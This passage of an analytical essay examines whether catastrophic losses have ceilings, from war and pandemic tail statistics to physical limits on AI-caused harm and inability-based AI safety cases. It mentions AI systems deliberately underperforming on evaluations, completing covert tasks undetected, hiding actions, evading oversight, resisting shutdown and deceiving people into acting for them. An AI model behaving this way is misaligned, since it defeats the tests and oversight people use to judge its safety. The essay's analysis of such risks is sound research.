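where H is the world population and L is the smallest toll included in the tail, here 145,000. Far below the limit, Z and Y are nearly equal, and the Second World War moves only from 228 to 231 million. A war that killed half of humanity would move from 3.6 to 5 billion, and Z grows without bound as Y approaches H. Since Z has no upper limit, they could fit an unbounded generalized Pareto distribution to it and convert the result back into deaths. The smoothness of this conversion is the main difference from simply cutting off the tail, according to Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*.

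The fitted shape parameter was 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13, which corresponds to an α of about 0.63. After conversion, the average toll of a conflict above the threshold, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean, is 36.9 million deaths at today's population. The average of the recorded tolls is 17.7 million.

Raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean by 9 percent, to 40.4 million, so an error in the population count has little effect on the estimate. A bigger uncertainty is whether the tail keeps its shape up to H. The data end at 19 percent of humanity, so the shape above that is extrapolated. If no war could kill more than a fifth of the people alive, which is consistent with the record, the mean from the simple Pareto formula would fall by a little under half.

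*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC, with a limit of 7.7 billion deaths. Among epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the average toll rose from 13.9 million in the records to 20.1 million after the correction. Only about 25 epidemics were that large, and the shape parameter of 1.62 has a standard error of 0.52, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. That range includes values that would give a finite mean even without a ceiling.

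In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) showed that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, explains the same data equally well. Simulated log-normal death tolls reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. The log-normal fitted significantly better over the full range, and the Pareto tail fitted only the 21 largest epidemics.

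Corral is right that the data do not establish a Pareto tail, but the ceiling also matters for the log-normal. With Corral's fitted parameters, the mean is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill over 7.7 billion people. Truncating the distribution at 7.7 billion lowers the mean to about 11 million, compared with Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million for all 72 epidemics.

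### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) likens the apparently infinite risk from pandemics to the dismal theorem, a result in climate economics. The economist Martin Weitzman asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now, when climate change might have made everyone much poorer.

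*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) sets today's consumption to 1 and future consumption to C. An extra unit of future consumption is worth $C^{-\eta}$, where η measures risk aversion. If η = 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today. The amount worth giving up today for an extra future unit is proportional to the expected value of $C^{-\eta}$.

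If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution whose spread is known, this expected value is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. As the logarithm of C falls, its probability then shrinks only as a power of the fall, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so the expected value is infinite however many observations there are.

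Weitzman made the expected loss finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor, which caps the loss. He derived the floor from how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion (η) is 2, one plausible value for that payment implies a floor of about 1 percent of today's consumption, and a value ten times larger implies a floor of about 0.1 percent.

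An extra unit is worth 10,000 times its present value at the first floor and a million times at the second. A 1 in 100,000 chance of ending up at the floor therefore adds 0.1 to the amount worth giving up today with the first floor and 10 with the second. According to the theorem, this amount grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. As with the Pareto losses, a ceiling makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on how high the ceiling is.

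### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One condition is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

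The tail also has to be heavy enough. Suppose the chance that consumption, C, falls below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to $c^a$. The expected value of $C^{-\eta}$ is then finite if a is greater than η. (Nordhaus puts the threshold for η one unit higher, apparently because he uses one symbol for two different exponents.) From declines in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, Nordhaus estimated a at 4.2, well above Weitzman's η of 2. The evidence is less reassuring for the most extreme declines, which matter most here. For declines of more than 70 percent, he estimated a at only 2.4, with a margin of error of 0.75 that he considered too narrow.

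Nordhaus also proposed a physical ceiling, based on a 400,000-year record of temperature and carbon dioxide in ice from Vostok, Antarctica. Warming itself releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation between the two overstates how much warming the gas causes. Nordhaus therefore used the correlation to set an upper bound. He suggested ruling out more than about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, whereas Weitzman had assumed a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C.

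Weitzman had anticipated a limit of this kind in his original article. Even if physics capped the temperature, nobody knows how much harm 10 or 12 degrees would do, so a ceiling on warming doesn't provide a usable ceiling on loss. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, added that anyone can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or changing the value assigned to consumption near zero, but the result is still a large number that depends on "obscure details" of how the analyst did it.

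Nordhaus has the stronger argument about the infinite expected loss, which comes from an unrealistic assumption about preferences. Weitzman's warning still holds if the loss is finite, because an estimate that changes a hundredfold with the choice of floor is of little use for setting policy.

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) looked for infinite means in three models that the American government had used to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They ran each model 100,000 times with varying inputs and estimated the tail exponent of the results. An exponent below 1 means the mean is infinite. Two models, DICE and PAGE, had thin tails. In the third, FUND, five of six estimators gave an exponent below 1 when the model discounted future welfare at 1 percent a year, and all six gave more than 1 at 3 percent. PAGE's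 thin tail is weak evidence against the theorem, because the model's designers had capped its uncertain inputs.

### Probable maximum loss

Insurers use the term "probable maximum loss" (PML), which has no single definition. For a factory, it may be the damage from a severe fire in which some of the protection fails. For a portfolio of houses on a hurricane coast, it is usually a percentile from a simulation, such as the loss with an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 250. That loss has an 18 percent chance of being exceeded at least once in 50 years, so a PML is a chosen level of risk, not a ceiling.

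A PML also doesn't show how large the losses beyond it are. Suppose an insurer faces one Pareto loss a year with α = 0.8. Its PML, the 1-in-250 loss, is then about 1,000 times the smallest possible loss. A Pareto tail has the same shape above any starting point, so the earlier table applies with the PML as the unit. If the largest possible loss is 1,000 times the PML, losses beyond the PML average 12 times the PML, and if it is a million times the PML, they average 59 times.

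Financial regulators use this kind of average, called expected shortfall, to decide how much capital a firm should hold. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) warns that expected shortfall can be infinite for very heavy tails, which makes it hard to interpret as a reserve. A very high ceiling makes the reserve finite, but possibly far larger than any firm could hold.

The insurer's real ceiling is the policy limit, the most the contract obliges it to pay. An insurer with 10,000 policies limited to $1 million each could owe up to $10 billion in claims from one hurricane, even if its PML for hurricanes is $2 billion. The ceiling also depends on the policy's wording, since some limits apply separately to each event and some exclude legal costs.

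A policy limit caps the insurer's payment without reducing the damage. If the largest possible loss is 8 billion and the policy limit is 1,000, the insurer pays the full loss in all but 1 in 250 cases. In the remaining cases it pays 1,000, which brings its average payment to about 16. The average loss is 380, so the insurer bears about 4 percent of the expected loss, and the policyholder, the victims or the government bear the rest.

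## Does harm from AI have a physical or logistical ceiling?

The only certain ceiling on harm from AI is the loss of everyone alive and everything people own. That ceiling is too high to reduce the expected loss much, so a useful limit has to be much lower.

Even a very capable AI system would need energy, chips, factories, laboratory work and transport to act on the physical world, and these needs might limit how fast harm can grow. But a limit on speed caps the total harm only if somebody intervenes. A process that ruins 1 percent of the world's farmland each month ruins 3 percent if people stop it after three months, and all of it within nine years if nobody does.

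Other limits, such as the number of nuclear warheads in the world, apply to only one route to harm. They are more useful for natural hazards than for adversaries because an attacker, unlike a storm, can respond to a blocked route by trying another or combining several.

Most proposed limits on harm from AI are logistical ceilings. They depend on available materials, energy, labor, access or time, and can be raised with effort. The limit on earthquake shaking at Yucca Mountain is trustworthy partly because nobody is trying to add stress to the fault. With AI, the person planning the harm, or the system itself, may be trying to raise the limit.

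### Three routes to extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon looked for such limits in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND Corporation report. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They counted only complete extinction, because they thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

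The nine nuclear-armed countries have just over 12,000 warheads. RAND's team concluded that detonating all of them would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The size of the stockpile is a fairly firm limit in the short run, because warheads take years to build. It is not a permanent limit, since the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

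A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. The main obstacle the team found to extinction by engineered disease was that isolated communities would survive unless something else killed them. The team considered extinction this way plausible in principle but could not determine how likely it was.

The team judged that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can also make much more powerful greenhouse gases, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the planet uninhabitable. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report calls this a "true extinction threat" and a potential disproof of the hypothesis, although the team was unsure how AI would be instrumental in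 it. Existing industry could produce that amount of gas, so the obstacle is that other people would probably notice, rather than a physical limit.

Vermeer lists four things an AI system would need to cause extinction by any of these routes: the objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. He may be right that an attempt would fail without all four, but they are mostly properties of the AI system, which developers can change. The need for human maintainers looks like the firmest limit, because power stations and data centers would soon shut down without workers. Yet in a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving AI-enabled adversaries. If so, the limit that physical access sets on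 harm could rise without anyone building a new machine.

The result is also less reassuring than it sounds because the test was extinction. A ceiling that leaves 800,000 survivors lowers the greatest possible death toll by 0.01 percent. And a system that already controlled governments and industry would not have to overcome all these obstacles at once, or in secret. RAND's team also acknowledged that an attacker might combine several methods, so separate limits on each method do not establish a limit on their combined harm.

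The study still helps identify limits on harm that people can lower. Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would help whether or not AI is the cause. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The calculations do not settle how to weigh those benefits against the risk.

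### A speed limit set by heat

The physical limit is much more explicit in one hypothetical case. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-replicating machines might turn living matter into copies of themselves and destroy the biosphere within days, a scenario usually called "gray goo". Nobody has built such a machine. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast this could happen.

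Copying speed imposes hardly any limit. A machine that copies itself every 100 seconds could in theory multiply enough to replace the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes per generation and can digest only certain things. Spreading around the world on the wind would take the machines about a month from one starting point, but much less from many.

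Waste heat is a tighter constraint. Rebuilding matter releases energy, and the Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it to space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T. The shortest time in which the machines could release a quantity of heat E without warming the surface above T is therefore

$$t = \frac{E}{4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4 - S}$$

R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates (0.97 here), σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, and S is the sunlight the surface absorbs, about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The bottom line of the formula is the heat the planet can lose beyond what the Sun supplies.

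Freitas puts the mass of all living matter at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. If rebuilding each kilogram releases 100 megajoules, rebuilding all of it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. In this simple model, the Earth's surface is normally at 281 kelvin, and 4 degrees of warming would let it lose an extra 10¹⁶ watts. Rebuilding all living matter within that limit would therefore take at least 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which Freitas gives as about 20 months. Other assumptions change the answer enormously.

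| Surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 degrees warmer) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19 degrees warmer) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Unlike the law of radiation, the energy released per kilogram depends on the design. Freitas considered 100 megajoules per kilogram realistic for current and foreseeable designs. Drexler had suggested that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Biology provides some support for the higher figure, since plants and other organisms use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, even though evolution has had a very long time to reduce that amount.

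Freitas chose 4 degrees because it was near the threshold at which people would immediately detect the warming, so it isn't a physical limit either. The 20 months apply to machines that spread slowly enough to stay near that threshold. Faster ones would run hotter, and people would detect them sooner.

Freitas also considered chemical shortages. Living things contain a much smaller proportion of sulfur than the machine designs of the time, so waiting for it might make copying up to 41 times slower, but a different design might need less. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that real machines would probably wear out after a finite number of copies. These practical limits could matter a great deal, but each depends on the machine.

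This ceiling has a sound physical basis but depends on one very uncertain input, which an engineer could deliberately improve. It limits the speed of destruction but not the total. Its value depends on someone watching for the heat and having a defense ready. Freitas was optimistic about both, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records that the computer scientist Bill Joy objected to the proposed defense itself.

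### The laboratory as a bottleneck

Researchers have directly measured a practical limit in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that together model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off, while the others had only the internet.

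The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, rate forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture alone, actual rate | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. People with AI did somewhat better on cell culture and generally got further through each task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

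With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are further obstacles for a real attacker.

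Even so, this is the best evidence of a physical bottleneck, and it surprised people who had expected AI to help more. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an account by one of the researchers who ran the trial, who reported that several people lowered their estimates of current risk as a result. But four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. If the bottleneck was the quality of advice, the next model might remove it, though new models would not affect a physical bottleneck.

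*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis, suggests that the models' advice was part of the reason. It examined conversations and notebooks from the task that people with AI found hardest to plan. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials, 56 seemed to have chosen correctly, and only 12 of those succeeded, about 21 percent. But only 29 of the 60 ended up with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench for people with a workable plan may have been as high as 41 percent. Many of the others failed because of mistakes that the models had made or failed to catch. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

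Other recent assessments also show AI doing better on a screen than at the bench:

- Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, while physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They cite *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet.
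- SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship model a score of about 61 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, compared with about 22 percent for human experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, saw no sudden jump over earlier models.
- *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a complete experiment of a routine kind. The best system passed 27 percent of the protocol tasks on a single attempt. With ten attempts it solved 36 of 50, but a user would still have to recognize which attempt was right.

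*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that security policy should not rely on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Inexperience is a poor candidate for a ceiling because no physical law prevents a novice from gaining experience, and an organized group can recruit people with the skills it lacks. Chan and colleagues also describe automated laboratories that can carry out parts of an experiment from AI-written instructions. They know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments confirmed it, so the barrier still matters. But it reflects how difficult the work is now, and the trial's measurement of that difficulty was out of date within about a year.

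### One component on most websites

Cyberattacks avoid most of these physical bottlenecks because copying a program takes almost no energy or material. An attack can spread as far as the vulnerable software does, and a single flaw in a widely used component can affect millions of systems.

Past losses have been large but far smaller than the economy. The NotPetya attack of 2017 began with a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million computers. The analytics firm Parametrix put the direct cost to large American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Microsoft estimated that the crashed computers were less than 1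 percent of all Windows machines.

Insurers' extreme scenarios are much larger. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London, working with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, modeled an attack on a major payments system that disrupted business worldwide. They estimated that the global economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years, averaged across three levels of severity with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The average is about 350 times the loss from NotPetya but under 1 percent of what the world produces in five years.

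The $16 trillion estimate depends on the modelers' choices about which systems fail and how long repairs take, so it is not a reliable maximum. Meteorologists make a similar choice when they decide which storm could have crossed a mountain range. There are no recorded losses between $10 billion and $3.5 trillion to check the modelers' choices against. The estimate also covers only one route to harm, and an attack that disabled electricity or water would cause a different kind of harm.

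An incident in October 2026 came close to testing whether such a ceiling exists. On October 21, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of them leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites were patched. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

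An attack through PHP could not directly reach the 30 percent of websites that do not use it, which is a real limit but not a very helpful one. It is less clear why the harm stayed far below that limit in the first days. Quick repairs and temporary closures probably helped, and attackers may have been slow or had other aims. Five days without a mass attack is also a short record, and an engineer would not conclude much about a dam from one storm that missed it.

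The strongest limits on cyber harm therefore come from defenders, who can repair flaws quickly, keep backups that an attacker cannot reach, and avoid depending on one component. AI can help with this work, as it did with PHP. It can also give attackers cheap labor, and the lack of it used to be one of their main constraints. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial of that effect, with 157 participants, which the British government's AI Security Institute commissioned. The trial ended in January 2026, so, like the biology trial, it tested models that developers have since surpassed.

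Cyber harm does not convincingly meet any of the four conditions for a defensible ceiling. No relevant physical limit applies below the number of connected machines, the loss estimates rest on untested assumptions, the historical record is short, and attackers can add machines and labor at little cost.

### Do today's limits bind a more capable system?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case that physical and social constraints will slow AI down. It distinguishes between improvements in AI methods, the products built on them, and the slow spread of those products through society. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange buildings, machines and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.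 Some knowledge comes only from trials in the world, which take time and sometimes kill people, so an AI system cannot learn everything by reasoning.

This fits the evidence from laboratories fairly well. Models that beat experts on written tests made little difference to how many novices finished the work. The argument is weaker for misuse, because many of the delays come from caution, and criminals don't wait for a safety review as a hospital would. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defenses at the point of attack, such as email filters and software repairs, and they expect AI to help defenders too. The PHP case supports them so far. But their approach makes the limit depend on how well defenders perform, so it is a poor basis for a maximum, even though it is a good reason to fund defenders.

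Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present obstacles would not hold back a much more capable system. They note that a spectator can be confident that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, they argue, people could list every method they know and still miss the one that a superhuman system would use. They add that such a system would not need a body at first, since it could pay people to act for it or deceive them into doing so.

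A list of known routes cannot establish a ceiling. RAND's team examined three, and a fourth might exist. But this argument, like Gilman's proof that rainfall must have a maximum, does not locate the limit. It shows that the real limit may be higher than anyone has calculated, but not how much higher or how soon a system could reach it. The comparison with chess also understates the difficulty, because a chess program has complete information and can rehearse millions of games before it plays, whereas a system designing a new material or organism would probably have to test it in the real world.

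The limits of present AI systems are less controversial. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that they cannot cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Companies are working hard on long-term planning because it also makes AI systems useful.

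*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines how quickly the physical limits themselves could rise. It describes AI systems that first make human workers more productive by directing them, then run factories in which robots build more robots, and eventually use molecular-scale manufacturing. At the robot stage, the labor shortage that slows industry today would shrink as output grew. A bottleneck in factories or transport would then be temporary, and how long it lasted would depend on how quickly the robots could double in number.

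Freitas's heat calculation shows how much room such growth would have. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Waste heat would have to reach about 10,000 trillion watts, 500 times as much, to warm the surface by 4 degrees in that model. At 2 percent growth a year, that would take over 300 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take nine. (This applies to fuels and nuclear power. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.)

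The physical ceiling on industry is real, but far too high to be much comfort. The limit that matters more is how quickly industry can double, which depends on mines, power lines, permits, machine tools and investors' patience. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence about how slowly these change now, since no economy has ever doubled its industry every year. They have less evidence about what happens once machines can do most of the work, because the historical cases all relied on human labor. An early sign of that change would be robots doing a large share of the work in the factories that make robots. If output there still grew no faster than in an ordinary factory, that would be good evidence that something other than labor is the bottleneck.

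## Can a limit on what an AI system can do serve as a safety argument?

A developer can argue that an AI system is too weak to cause a given harm. This inability argument is the closest equivalent in AI safety to designing a dam for the probable maximum flood. If the system cannot cause the harm, nobody has to estimate how likely the harm is.

Inability arguments are usually part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Clymer and colleagues applied the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the system would not cause one even if it could, or that other AI systems have verified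 its safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, and that these arguments would stop working once systems crossed dangerous thresholds.

### Failing the right tests

Nobody can safely test whether a system could cause a real catastrophe, so testers give it proxy tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network. The argument that Clymer and colleagues describe needs five claims to be true:

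1. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the real attack.
2. The system fails them even after fine-tuning, which here means extra training on demonstrations of how to succeed.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
4. The system will not gain the ability during use, by learning or because somebody modifies it.
5. The testers can compete with real attackers, and with the system itself, at finding ways to cause harm.

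Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers do not understand the third claim well. The system might be able to succeed in a way the demonstrations did not show, or the testers might have used too few demonstrations. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training or pretend to be weaker than it is.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. It starts with risk models, derives proxy tasks from them, sets the test conditions and connects the results to the claim that the risk is acceptable. This structure lets critics challenge individual steps.

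Failing every trial of a task does not prove that a system is unable to do it. Suppose each attempt is independent and has a 1 percent chance of success. Testers who ran 30 trials would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who could make 300 attempts, and recognize one that worked, would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding.

Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, which developers can demonstrate by showing that the system also fails easier versions of the task. They consider the argument potentially strong when the margin is large, but weak for more advanced systems, because a system that could automate half of cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

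### Anthropic's biology thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, many developers have published frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

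In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier threshold of this kind, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). This places the burden of proof correctly, because the company did not have to show that the model was dangerous before acting.

Anthropic no longer argues that its model lacks the capabilities covered by the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns known weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as having them. The company gives only vetted users direct access to the model and sells it to everyone else as Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block some work in biology. The safety argument for known weapons therefore depends on the vetting and those safeguards.

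For novel weapons, Anthropic still relies on the argument that its models lack the ability to help, but with less confidence than before. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

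That doubt seems justified, because a test measures a model that already exists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also points out that the CB-2 finding depends on tests that take a lot of human work. Expert judgment is probably the best measure of novel research, but it is hard to repeat for every new model.

A single threshold also gives little warning before a model crosses it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding lower levels, based on how much a model reduces each bottleneck to making a weapon. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. According to *Section 2*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk.

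### The same steps as PMP

The comparison with PMP is only an analogy, not a finding from either field, but it holds for most of the steps.

| PMP | Inability argument | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect extreme storms | Choose tasks that represent known routes to harm | The worst case is missing |
| Maximize each storm's moisture | Train and prompt the system to do its best | The real maximum is higher |
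| Move storms to the basin | Apply test results to real attacks | Conditions differ |
| Add an allowance for warming | Leave a margin below the threshold | Growth uses up the margin |
| Raise the estimate after a larger storm | Reassess after somebody finds a new ability | The discovery comes too late |

A set of tasks is incomplete, just as a storm catalog is, and Clymer and colleagues expect testers to miss some routes to harm. The maximization step is also incomplete in both fields. Meteorologists increase a storm's moisture but not its winds, and testers can fine-tune a model but will probably not find the best scaffolding, the software that users later build around the model to help it plan or use tools.

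Some tests also become too easy. Without its safeguards, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed to be saturated. A saturated test gives only a lower bound on ability, just as a bucket that overflows in a storm gives only a lower bound on the rainfall.

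Developers can also compare one model with another. Anthropic argued that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, because it was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a sensible shortcut, but any mistake in assessing Mythos 5 would carry over to Sonnet 5.

Margins are hard to set because progress is uneven. According to *Overview*, another part of the outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, progress on a general capability index had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast by the time Anthropic assessed the model, depending on when the change is taken to begin. A margin meant to cover six months of progress at the old rate would last only about six weeks to three months at the new one.

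The evidence that an AI system cannot do a task can be much stronger than the evidence for any PMP estimate, provided testers have thought of the task. They can run a model thousands of times in a week, whereas an engineer may wait centuries for a storm near PMP.

Unlike a storm, an AI model might recognize that it is being measured and deliberately underperform. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 doing this, but the model was among the most capable the company had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Findings that a model is unable to do something also go out of date within months, while PMP estimates take decades. A developer can at least withdraw a model that turns out to be more capable than it thought, unless it has published the model's weights.

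### An agreed limit

Developers could also agree not to build systems above a certain level of ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit.

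Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had made the case for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published scores on a logarithmic scale. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

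A limit on this scale might not last long. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If labs set limits 0.05 apart, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to move from one to the next at the old rate, but would take less than four months at the new one. The recent rate may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

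Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with the company's own scores. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks in using it for a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's examples, with scores on a capability index where higher is better.

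| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

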